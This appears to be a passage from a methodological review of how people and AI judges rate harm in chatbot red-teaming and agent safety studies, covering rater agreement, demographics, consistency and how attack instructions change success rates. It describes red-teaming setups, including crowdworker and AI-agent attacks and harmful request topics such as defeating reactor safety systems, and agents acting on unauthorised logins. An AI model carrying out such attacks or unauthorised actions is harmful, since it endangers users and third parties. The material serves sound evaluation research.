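The highest agreement figure comes from a study of AI agents. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stayed safe during long tasks with simulated tools, such as booking tickets or reorganising files. An AI evaluator judged every run. To check it, two people independently read the complete records of 216 runs without seeing the AI's verdicts, and labelled each run safe, unsafe or a technical failure. They agreed on 210 runs (97 per cent). The paper reports only raw agreement, but kappa was probably high too. The AI evaluator's results for the three models in the sample suggest that about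 a third of the runs were safe, which would make kappa roughly 0.94.

The annotators had a separate written criterion for each case. In one case, a user asks the agent to use the office login to book seats at a show for "the product leads". The criterion requires the agent to notice, before booking, that it doesn't know who the product leads are or which of several accounts to use. The annotators only had to check whether the agent had noticed. Software and expert reviewers had already decided the harder question of whether booking on a guess is unsafe. Some of the criteria are disputable. For example, the benchmark counts wasteful planning as a safety failure, but many people would call it merely inefficient.

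Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers far less guidance in 2022, leaving "harmful" undefined. On the full scale from 0 to 4, kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was only 0.32, compared with 0.49 on whether the attack had succeeded. Part of the gap comes from the use of Fleiss's kappa, a version for several raters that treats a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 0 and a 4. People who agreed that an attack had worked, but not on how well, therefore counted as disagreeing. The paper describes the agreement as poor to fair, and even its highest kappa, 0.55 among the reviewers alone, is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

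Written rules do not necessarily improve agreement much. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), annotators judged whether a Google chatbot had broken a particular rule from the company's content policy. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.50 on a four-point scale and 0.47 for a yes or no, about the same as in the 2022 study. The rules used general words such as "promote" and "dangerous", and annotators disagreed over whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it and whether bull riding is dangerous. A company's policy has to cover thousands of situations with a few such words, whereas each criterion in the agent study covered one situation.

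Agreement was lower still in the DICES ratings. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States label the same 350 conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers dropped 19 raters whose work looked careless, leaving 104. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the men's labels with the women's and found agreement of 0.175 on a version of alpha. At that level, two raters picked at random would give the same label to about 57 per cent of the conversations, compared with about 48 per cent by chance.

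The scoring rule may be partly responsible. Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" was enough for the whole conversation to count as unsafe. A rater who answered "yes" by mistake to 2 per cent of the questions would label 28 per cent of safe conversations unsafe.

Agreement also depends on the material being judged. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for the point between harmless and harmful where people disagree most. They had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 requests at eleven levels of harm, from 0.0 to 1.0, and chose 150, mostly from the middle levels. One hundred people in the United States rated each one from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI had answered it helpfully. A question about the weather marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked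 the top.

Ratings varied most for requests written at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive was a request for what the academic literature documents about self-harm incidents, which could come from a student or from someone in danger. People disagreed much less about the controls, which were three plainly harmful requests that averaged 92 and three harmless ones that averaged 7. The scale accounts for some of this, since ratings that average near 100 have little room to differ. Either way, a red-teaming exercise will show high agreement if most of its transcripts are flat refusals and obvious successes, and lower agreement among the same evaluators if the organisers have already filtered those out.

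### Differences between groups

Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters to fill twelve groups defined by age and ethnicity, so that researchers could test whether people's backgrounds explain their disagreements. Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated the ratio of agreement within each group to agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the group has a shared view, while a ratio below 1 means that its members agree more with outsiders than with each other.

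Neither age nor gender made a significant difference by itself. Among the ethnic groups, only Latine (Latino or Latina) raters had a ratio significantly different from 1, at 1.14. Larger differences appeared when the researchers combined ethnicity with gender:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
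| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Across the whole panel, a third of the ratings were "unsafe". A panel of people who judged like the white men would have rated only about a quarter of the same chatbot's outputs "unsafe".

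These groups are small, though, and nine people can't represent all white men. After the researchers corrected for running many tests, the white men's ratio was the only one in the table that remained significant. Agreement was also low in every group. Even the Latine women, who agreed most, reached only 0.24, so people of the same ethnicity and gender still disagreed about most of the things that divided the whole panel.

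*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) approached the same question with Bayesian multilevel models, a type of mixed model. It added a second set of conversations, with raters in India as well as the United States, bringing the total to 1,340 conversations. The researchers compared seven models, some of which treated race, gender and age as separate influences while others let them combine. Combinations of these traits had a major effect on ratings, and that effect also depended on how harmful the conversation was. A group could therefore look average overall but judge one kind of content quite differently from other raters.

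Different characteristics may matter for other material. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their method to social media comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. Age and region of the world both made a significant difference there, although age had made none for the chatbot conversations. An organiser who wants a varied panel therefore can't just copy the categories that mattered in another study.

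### How much a person's background explains

Significance tests show whether a difference is likely to be real, but not how much of the disagreement it explains. Li and colleagues estimated that features of the requests, such as the type of harmful act and the values at stake, explained 27 per cent of the variation in their harm ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits.

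Raters completed questionnaires on their values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI, and the researchers condensed the resulting 21 measures into three. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Ethnicity, income, religion and sexual orientation had no detectable effect on their own.

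Some traits mattered more for particular kinds of request. For instance, political views and ethnicity changed how strongly people reacted to potential harm to children. These effects were all very small. The largest changed a rating by less than 0.04 standard deviations when the trait and the feature of the request each rose by one standard deviation.

That leaves about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained. Some of it comes from the requests, because the researchers' categories didn't capture everything in the text. When they used a language model's internal representation of each request instead, the text explained 39 per cent of the variation. The remainder includes each person's severity, particular reactions and passing inconsistency, which the study did not measure separately.

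A prediction test suggests that evaluators disagree at least partly because each has habits of judgement that carry over from one request to the next. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it worked from the panel's average ratings instead. When it worked from a written summary of the person's values, which it had inferred from the same 100 ratings, the average error was 23.3 points. People's values therefore seem to explain some of these habits, but a summary of those values leaves out much of the information in the ratings.

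Maurer and colleagues also found few effects of background in their 2026 reanalysis of ratings of hateful and offensive comments. People wrote these comments, so the results may not fully apply to AI outputs. The researchers tested up to 5,264 possible effects of the annotator, the text and the two combined, and kept those clearly different from zero. Seven effects remained in the set of offensiveness ratings that an earlier study had linked to demographics. Five concerned the text alone, such as how many hateful words it contained, and two concerned how different annotators reacted to the text. For example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In a set of hate-speech ratings, 15 effects remained, and again none was a characteristic of the annotator alone.

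For a third set, the researchers randomly divided the annotators into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. The only personal characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves was a moral value, namely how important the person considered it to protect vulnerable people from harm. About half of all the effects appeared in both halves. Many of the apparent group differences would therefore probably change if someone recruited a second panel to match the first.

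Two of their other findings show that such analyses can easily mislead. In the fourth set, the best predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator wanted the comment removed and whether they minded seeing it. But these are almost the same judgement as the rating, so they explain very little. In the hate-speech data, Hindu annotators appeared lenient towards comments with many misspellings and non-Latin characters. The researchers attributed this to chance, because Hindu annotators had happened to receive more of those comments and tended to rate them as not hateful.

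In a red-team exercise, a few individuals can affect the results more than any group does. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. The workers rated about 35 per cent of attacks as successful, a figure that mostly reflects what those 50 people considered a success. The main comparisons between chatbots held up when the researchers controlled for the most prolific workers, as one would expect if each worker was about equally strict with every chatbot.

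### Experts and crowds

The company's own trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations rated by the DICES panel. Their label differed from the panel's majority verdict on 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and the reverse happened in 4 per cent. Different mistakes on borderline conversations should have produced a more even split, so the experts evidently needed less apparent harm to call a conversation unsafe.

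This doesn't show that the experts were right, because they wrote the guidelines for raters, and their labels partly record what the company had decided to prohibit. The questions covered political opinions and brand promotion as well as physical danger, and an ordinary person may see nothing unsafe in a chatbot that praises a product.

Majority voting also makes the gap look larger. A conversation that 45 of the 104 raters considered unsafe would count as safe. If the researchers had required only a third of raters to object, the crowd would have agreed with the experts on more of the conversations the experts considered unsafe, but it would also have flagged more that they considered safe.

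Aroyo and colleagues had one expert label each conversation and a pool of five verify the label. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but checking a label is a weaker test of agreement than labelling independently. The data therefore don't show how often the experts would have disagreed if each had worked alone.

When experts do work independently, they can disagree a lot, as the earlier ratings by mental-health experts and diabetes clinicians showed. Professional knowledge can help them spot a wrong dose, but it helps less in deciding how much a cold tone or a missing warning should count against an otherwise correct answer.

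Expertise should change the verdict most when the harm depends on a fact that only some people can check. Wan and colleagues partly avoided the need for expertise by counting a reply about weapons or hacking as a successful attack if it gave the steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the reply also had to be capable of causing harm. A non-expert can apply the rule for weapons and hacking consistently, but it does not separate useless instructions from dangerous ones. An organiser who wants to know how much danger a chatbot adds would still need a chemist or a security specialist to tell them apart.

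### Matching evaluators to the people concerned

Weidinger and colleagues counted personal experience as a form of expertise. They argued that someone who belongs to a group knows the insults and stereotypes aimed at it, and has a better claim than an outsider to decide what offends that group. They applied this idea in January 2024 with 313 people in the United States, who produced and judged 8,360 conversations with a Google chatbot.

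Software generated a different set of instructions for each attack, specifying a rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. The red-teamer then chose a topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group, such as Black women. Two other people then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule (definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not), and each wrote a short explanation. Medical professionals judged the conversations about medicine, fact-checkers those about public affairs, and members of the target group those about hate speech and stereotypes.

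To test whether the matching made a difference, the researchers gave some of the conversations to people outside the target group. Members of the group judged that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases. The figure for outsiders is uncertain, because the paper gives 30 per cent in its text but 38 and 39 per cent in its tables, and none of these fits the separate results for the two rules, which are more useful. For hate speech, members found a violation in 50 per cent of cases and outsiders in 40 or 41 per cent, a significant difference. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

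The written explanations suggest that the two groups looked for different things. Members of the target group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more likely to excuse a reply because it included a disclaimer or a partial refusal. Because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, a difference of ten percentage points may understate how much the two groups disagreed about which conversations were harmful.

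The ten-point difference is uncertain. Only 17 per cent of these conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different conversations. The significance tests treat every rating as independent, but each annotator judged many conversations, so a few severe annotators could have affected the result. The instructions may also have contributed to the difference by telling matched annotators that judging harm to a group was "best done by people who belong to that group", which could make anyone more alert to offence.

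Even if the difference is real, finding violations more often doesn't show that members of the target group judge more accurately. They may recognise insults that outsiders miss, or they may have a lower threshold for hate speech, and the study had no independent answers that could distinguish the two. Weidinger and colleagues would still prefer the members' judgement on grounds of legitimacy, because they are the people the hate speech would harm. That choice is defensible, but it rests on a view about whose opinion should count, not on a measurement of accuracy.

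Belonging to the target group made no clear difference to how often red-teamers' attacks succeeded. They broke the assigned rule in 26 per cent of attempts against their own group and 29 per cent against other groups. This evidence suggests that matching people to the target group matters more when organisers choose judges than when they choose attackers.

### Arbitration

When two annotators' ratings were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, an arbitrator with the same relevant background as the annotators read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings and assured arbitrators that neither annotator would learn of the decision.

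Arbitrators usually accepted part of each annotator's argument. In one conversation, a user asked for controversial women and the chatbot listed only conservatives. One annotator thought this was biased. The arbitrator agreed that the list was one-sided but couldn't think of many equally controversial women who weren't conservative, and mostly sided with the other annotator.

Ratings that are only one step apart don't go to an arbitrator. This includes "probably broken" and "probably not broken", even though those are opposite answers to the question that decides the attack success rate. Arbitration therefore covers only disagreements where at least one annotator was certain. An organiser who needs a yes or no for every conversation would have to send the disagreements where both were unsure to an arbitrator too, or decide beforehand how to count them.

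Reading both annotators' explanations can help an arbitrator notice something one of them missed, but it can also lead the arbitrator to side with whoever wrote more persuasively. Weidinger and colleagues judged the explanations thoughtful, and the examples they print support that. But they did not compare arbitrators with third raters who had seen only the conversation, so it is unclear whether reading the explanations made the verdicts more accurate.

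### Keeping disagreement or settling it

Aroyo and colleagues argue against reducing many ratings to a single correct label, because differences of opinion can show how a system will affect different people. An average can hide these differences. A request with an average harm rating of 50 might have received 50 from everybody, or 10 from half the panel and 90 from the other half. Weidinger and colleagues accept the argument but point out that red-teaming has to produce a clear recommendation.

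Disagreement among raters is worth keeping only if it is sincere. Both Aroyo and colleagues and Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from carelessness or poor training. One warning sign that led to the removal of DICES raters was giving every conversation the same label. A bored rater would do this, but so might someone who sincerely believes that a chatbot's words can't hurt anyone. The exclusions removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters, so a quality check can also change whose opinions the data contain.

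Written explanations make it easier to decide how to handle a disagreement. If two annotators understand "promote" differently, the organisers can add a sentence to the rule and ask them again. If both understand the rule but disagree about whether a flattering stereotype is harmful, a more detailed rule could still make their labels match, but only because the organisers had already chosen whose view would prevail.

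Discarding the cases on which human annotators disagree makes an AI evaluator's results look better than they are. Chen and colleagues compared their AI evaluator with two annotators only on the 210 runs where the annotators agreed, and it matched them on 202, or 96 per cent. They left out only six disputed runs, which hardly affects the result. But if annotators agreed only about as well as the reviewers did in 2022, the same procedure would discard many more transcripts, probably the borderline ones on which an AI evaluator most needs testing.

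An organisation can keep every rating and still reach one decision if it chooses a rule for combining them before it sees the results. It could follow the majority, act whenever a third of the evaluators object, or give extra weight to the people whom the output targets. The right rule depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms, and on whether the harm would fall mainly on a minority who would be outvoted. If the organisation also publishes the individual ratings, a regulator or another developer who weighs these factors differently can apply a different rule.

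## How consistent one evaluator is across repeats, wordings and sequences

Any rule for combining evaluators' ratings assumes that each person would give roughly the same rating again, and on some tasks people do. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an expert in medieval Latin labelled the grammar of documents full of stock phrases, and labelled many of those phrases again weeks or months later with no record of the earlier decisions. The part-of-speech labels matched 99.3 per cent of the time, and the decisions about which word each word depends on matched every time. The paper treats these figures as an upper limit because stock phrases are the easiest material to label consistently.

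Judgements about meaning are less stable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments, give each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story, and repeat the work months later. The expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Someone who reads an AI agent's transcript twice might likewise pick out the same step both times but call it a careless mistake at first and a breach of authorisation later.

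### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't record an opinion the rater really holds. They mainly criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on human ratings of their answers, but extend the argument to harm ratings in red-teaming. They start from Philip Converse's 1964 survey finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

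They sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no real opinion but responds because the task requires an answer. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever the wording or situation brings to mind, so it partly reflects the person's values but may change with the wording. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as confusion about the scale. A genuine preference is an opinion the person really holds, although it may be only partly formed.

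Each kind of inconsistency calls for a different response. Suppose a reviewer scores the leaked home address 1, then 4 a week later. The organisers should discard the scores if the reviewer had no view about it. But if the reviewer was thinking about the privacy warning the first time and the leak the second, a clearer harm criterion might fix the problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. Repeating an item later should expose non-attitudes, and rewording it should expose constructed preferences. Swapping the order of two answers should catch careless raters. Comparing a person's ratings of several items that involve the same value should show whether they have a coherent position on it. Someone who consistently takes "harmful" to mean "offensive" would pass all four tests, so organisers have to use other methods, such as interviews, to find differences of interpretation.

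### Identical answers with different scores

The researchers applied the first two tests to existing ratings by paid online participants, drawn from two datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the quality of each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100. For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests were.

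Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the two answers differed, and different answers can deserve different scores. A robustness check in the same paper gives a rate of 54.9 per cent for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from 43,933 pairs, so the two calculations evidently counted different things. The PluriHarms figure includes pairs in which one request was plainly worse than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the person gave the higher score to the request that the researchers considered more harmful.

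A stricter search of PRISM found 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same message. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one non-attitude, a person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. One artefact was a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words, which the same person scored at 1 elsewhere.

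This classification is weak evidence that the four kinds exist. The researchers decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. They then cited the close match between content and category as a sign that the categories are meaningful, although they had used the content to assign the categories. They also chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people score an identical answer the same way.

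Participants may have rated some of the repeated replies at the same time, rather than on separate occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two answers from the same model together, and a model may well give the same reply twice to a short message. If a participant rated two identical replies on one screen differently, that is little evidence of whether their opinions last from one day to the next.

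### The same request in different words

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in it. One researcher judged that three of the pairs were the same request in different words. Across these three pairs, a person's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8 per cent of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5 per cent, and by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent.

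| Subject of the two requests | People who rated both | Average harm scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Looking for weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Nearly all the large differences came from the last two pairs. For the app, the averages were almost identical, so neither wording consistently raised people's scores. Perhaps some people found the first wording worse and others the second. They might also have scored the same wording differently if they had read it twice, but nobody did, so we can't tell from the data. Li and colleagues put the requests in a new random order for each person, so one version might have followed a request about self-harm and the other a question about writing a CV. Random order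 keeps these sequence effects from biasing the averages, but it adds to the differences within one person's scores.

The reactor pair is better evidence that wording matters, because the two versions' average scores were 15 points apart and chance differences should mostly cancel out in an average. One person gave the two versions 100 and 0. But the versions may not have looked equivalent to the raters. One version mentioned overriding controls and ignoring alarms, while the other began with a request for a plan to maximise power output, which could sound like an ordinary engineering goal to someone who knows little about reactors. A nuclear engineer might have given both the same score. If so, the inconsistency came from a lack of knowledge, and the organisers would need better-informed evaluators.

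In the other four pairs, the researcher judged one request to be more harmful, for instance because it involved younger children or asked for more graphic detail. In 7.9 per cent of cases, people scored the milder request more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. That is hard to explain as a difference in values, though the person may have misread the scale. In most other cases, the two scores were within 15 points of each other, which is reasonable if someone thinks both requests are very harmful.

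Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average scores for the two wordings differed by 17.7 points, yet only about 13 per cent of participants gave the wordings in either pair scores 15 or more points apart. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the sample is too small to settle much.

### Why consistent evaluators might look harsher

PluriHarms claims that inconsistent evaluators are also more lenient. If so, they would bias an attack success rate downwards. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, then divided the variance of each person's scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the panel, with the lower ratios, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between a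 person's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

But the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgements. The requests differ in harm by design, so a person who gives a mild privacy question and a serious one different scores will have a higher variance within the theme than a person who gives both 100. The ratio can therefore make people who distinguish carefully between requests look inconsistent.

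It can also create a false link between consistency and harshness, because someone who scores most things close to 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the person's overall variance only partly corrects for this. Suppose 11 requests have true harm scores from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and the five most harmful share a theme. One evaluator always scores 30 points too high and another always scores 30 points too low, with scores limited to between 0 and 100.

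| Evaluator | Scores for the five requests | Variance within the theme | Variance across all 11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 20 | 687 | 0.03 |
| Lenient | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 250 | 687 | 0.36 |

The lenient evaluator appears about 12 times as inconsistent, although both apply their own standard perfectly. For a theme of mild requests, the result would be reversed, because the lenient evaluator's scores would bunch at zero. The themes in PluriHarms are all kinds of harm, and the software could leave harmless requests without a theme, so the requests that counted were probably more harmful than average. A ceiling effect could therefore account for some or all of the reported link. Researchers could test this by having people rate the same mid-scale requests twice and checking whether the harsher people change their scores less.

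The paper's headline result is that filtering out the least consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests, but this figure seems to add two separate results. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five people and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3 per cent) when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 of 150, or 18.7 per cent. The figure for removing inconsistent annotators should then be 11.3 per cent, and it comes from removing half of all the annotators. The remaining half was also harsher, so some verdicts would have changed even if consistency had no effect.

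Annotators' traits predicted almost nothing about their ratios. A mixed model of 97 annotators included age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological measures, and none had a statistically significant effect. The theme of the requests accounted for more than four times as much variance in the ratios as differences between people did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that organisers can't improve consistency by screening evaluators by background. This conclusion fits the small effects of background on harm ratings in general. However, the ratio mixes inconsistency with discernment, so it could hide the effect of a trait that influences only one of them.

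### Inattention and random noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation for inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistency persists among annotators who passed attention checks and who rated clear-cut items sensibly. They add that it varies with wording and content, which they would not expect if people had merely lost interest.

The first reply rules out only serious inattention. Li and colleagues hid three checks among the requests, each telling participants to give a score within a certain range, and excluded the eight people out of 108 who failed any of them. Someone who skims one item in ten at random would still pass all three checks 73 per cent of the time. The typical participant took 65 minutes to answer 60 questionnaire items and rate 150 requests, which left less than half a minute for each request. The second reply does not rule out inattention,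 which could also vary with content, because a technical request is easier to misread than a question about a bank's executives.

Another objection is that statisticians can already deal with inconsistency by adding terms to their models for noisy people and ambiguous items. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistent judgements tend to be lenient, whereas such models usually assume symmetrical errors. This reply is only as strong as the link between consistency and harshness. They also reply that the four kinds of rating need different treatment, and that a single noise term would hide the difference between a person with no opinion and a person whose opinion depends on the wording. This second reply is stronger, but it helps in practice only if researchers can tell the two apart. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look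 identical in the data.

They also accept that some inconsistency is informative. If someone prefers one answer to another in 75 per cent of contexts, that is a weak preference, and a developer may reasonably use it. Similarly, if a reviewer flags the same borderline output three times out of four, that rate helps show how borderline it is.

### When harmful outputs become rare

An evaluator's verdict also depends on what else they have been reading. As developers make chatbots safer, evaluators see fewer harmful outputs, and research on other tasks suggests this could change their judgement in two opposite ways.

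Evaluators may widen their idea of what is harmful when harmful outputs become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, had people classify coloured dots one at a time. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to call innocuous ones unethical. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

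Rarity has the opposite effect in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in X-ray images of luggage. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they learn to expect no target and stop looking sooner.

The first effect is more likely when outputs are short and the evaluator reads each one in full, then decides whether it is bad enough to count as harmful. With fewer plainly harmful answers for comparison, a slightly rude answer can seem worse than before. The second is more likely when the evaluator has to find the harm, as in an agent's transcript of several hundred steps or a long reply that reveals a house number at the end. Feedback should also matter, because evaluators who learn after each item whether they were right will notice that "harmful" is usually the wrong answer and become more reluctant to give it. Without feedback, nothing stops their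 standard from drifting.

Both effects distort comparisons between an old version of a chatbot and a new one. Suppose 20 per cent of the old version's outputs are harmful and another 20 per cent are borderline. An evaluator flags all the harmful outputs and a quarter of the borderline ones, or 25 per cent of all outputs. The new version produces the same share of borderline outputs, but the evaluator now flags half of them. The rate therefore falls only to 20 per cent, even though the share of harmful outputs has halved. If the evaluator instead missed more of the harmful outputs because they were rarer, the new version would look safer than it is. An evaluator can make both errors in one exercise, for example by flagging a mildly sarcastic remark and overlooking the step at which an agent used a colleague's login.

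It is unknown whether either effect occurs when people judge AI outputs. The unethical requests in the 2018 experiments are the closest material, because people had to read them and make a moral judgement. As a precaution, organisers can mix outputs from both versions in random order, so that the same people judge both against the same background. If only new outputs are available, organisers can add enough known harmful ones to keep the share of harmful outputs steady.

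### Hidden repeats in practice

Hidden repeats can also reveal drift, a gradual change in an evaluator's standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used them while studying whether the phrase "rather than" annoys readers of research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate, unsure or too garbled to read, without knowing which papers they came from. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers. The researchers kept some uses from older papers, which rarely annoyed anyone, in the second batch because Levari and colleagues had shown that the mix of items can change people's standards.

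The first annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items (76 per cent) and the second to 67 (84 per cent). The two agreed on 74 per cent of all items, so the first annotator was barely more consistent over time than the pair were with each other. These are judgements of taste by two people who expected the phrase to annoy them, so the percentages don't apply to judgements of harm, though the method does. The changes gave little sign that the work had made the annotators more irritable. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. Most of the other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

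The total can hide instability in the label that matters most. The first annotator found about 9 per cent of all items annoying, so probably only about seven of the 80 repeated items had that label at first, and four of them lost it. In a red-team exercise with few harmful outputs, a random selection of repeats would mostly measure how consistently evaluators judge harmless ones. Organisers should therefore repeat a larger share of the flagged outputs, along with some near misses.

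The repeats also couldn't show whether an annotator's standard had changed between batches, because each repeated item appeared twice in the same batch. The second annotator labelled 5.6 per cent of the uses in recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, with little change within either batch. The annotator's standard may have changed, or the second batch may have contained more annoying sentences.

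Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably in a different session. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also advise using at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, so a red-teamer who judges only 200 outputs would need a higher percentage. Even with 20 repeats, if someone keeps 80 per cent of their labels, the standard error of that figure is about nine percentage points. This is precise enough to identify a person who answers almost at random, but not to rank two careful evaluators.

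A changed label may also mean that the evaluator has learned something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied how annotators' competence developed by having them identify techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after their main annotation work. If red-teamers get better at recognising a subtle leak, their later labels will disagree with their earlier ones, and an organiser who looked only at consistency would penalise them for improving. Including some outputs with known answers among the repeats would show whether the later labels are more accurate.

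## How instructions and definitions of harm change the result

If organisers change the standard for judging harm, the reported attack success rate will change, even if evaluators apply each standard with perfect consistency. Instructions also influence what red-teamers try to make the system do, before anyone labels a reply.

Instructions can affect whether red-teamers discover that a chatbot gives out home addresses. Ganguli and colleagues told their crowdworkers to make the assistant "behave badly", suggested a few topics, such as how to rob a bank, and encouraged them to make up their own. A red-teamer with those instructions might well think to ask for someone's address. In 2021, Jing Xu and colleagues at Meta instead told crowdworkers to get a chatbot to use offensive language, which they defined as hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. Those workers had no reason to ask for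 an address, so they would probably have missed the leak. Their results don't measure whether the chatbot protects privacy.

### Simulated red-teamers with different instructions

In their 2026 review of 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues found that instructions differed in thirteen ways. They ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some gave no examples of attacks, and some did not define harm. They also differed in how specific the risk was, what expertise red-teamers needed, which system they attacked, what they were allowed to do, whether they also judged the replies, how the organisers scored success, the format for reporting findings, limits on time or attempts, whether red-teamers worked at the same time, and their pay.

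To test some of these differences, the researchers used AI agents as attackers. They started with five sets of instructions written for people, from exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most detailed one added a request for a recipe for a particular poison.

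The same attacking model wrote 100 requests from each of the 45 sets, then refined them against five chatbots whose weights anyone can download. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable replies. A single AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
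| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% middle, 17.3% detailed |

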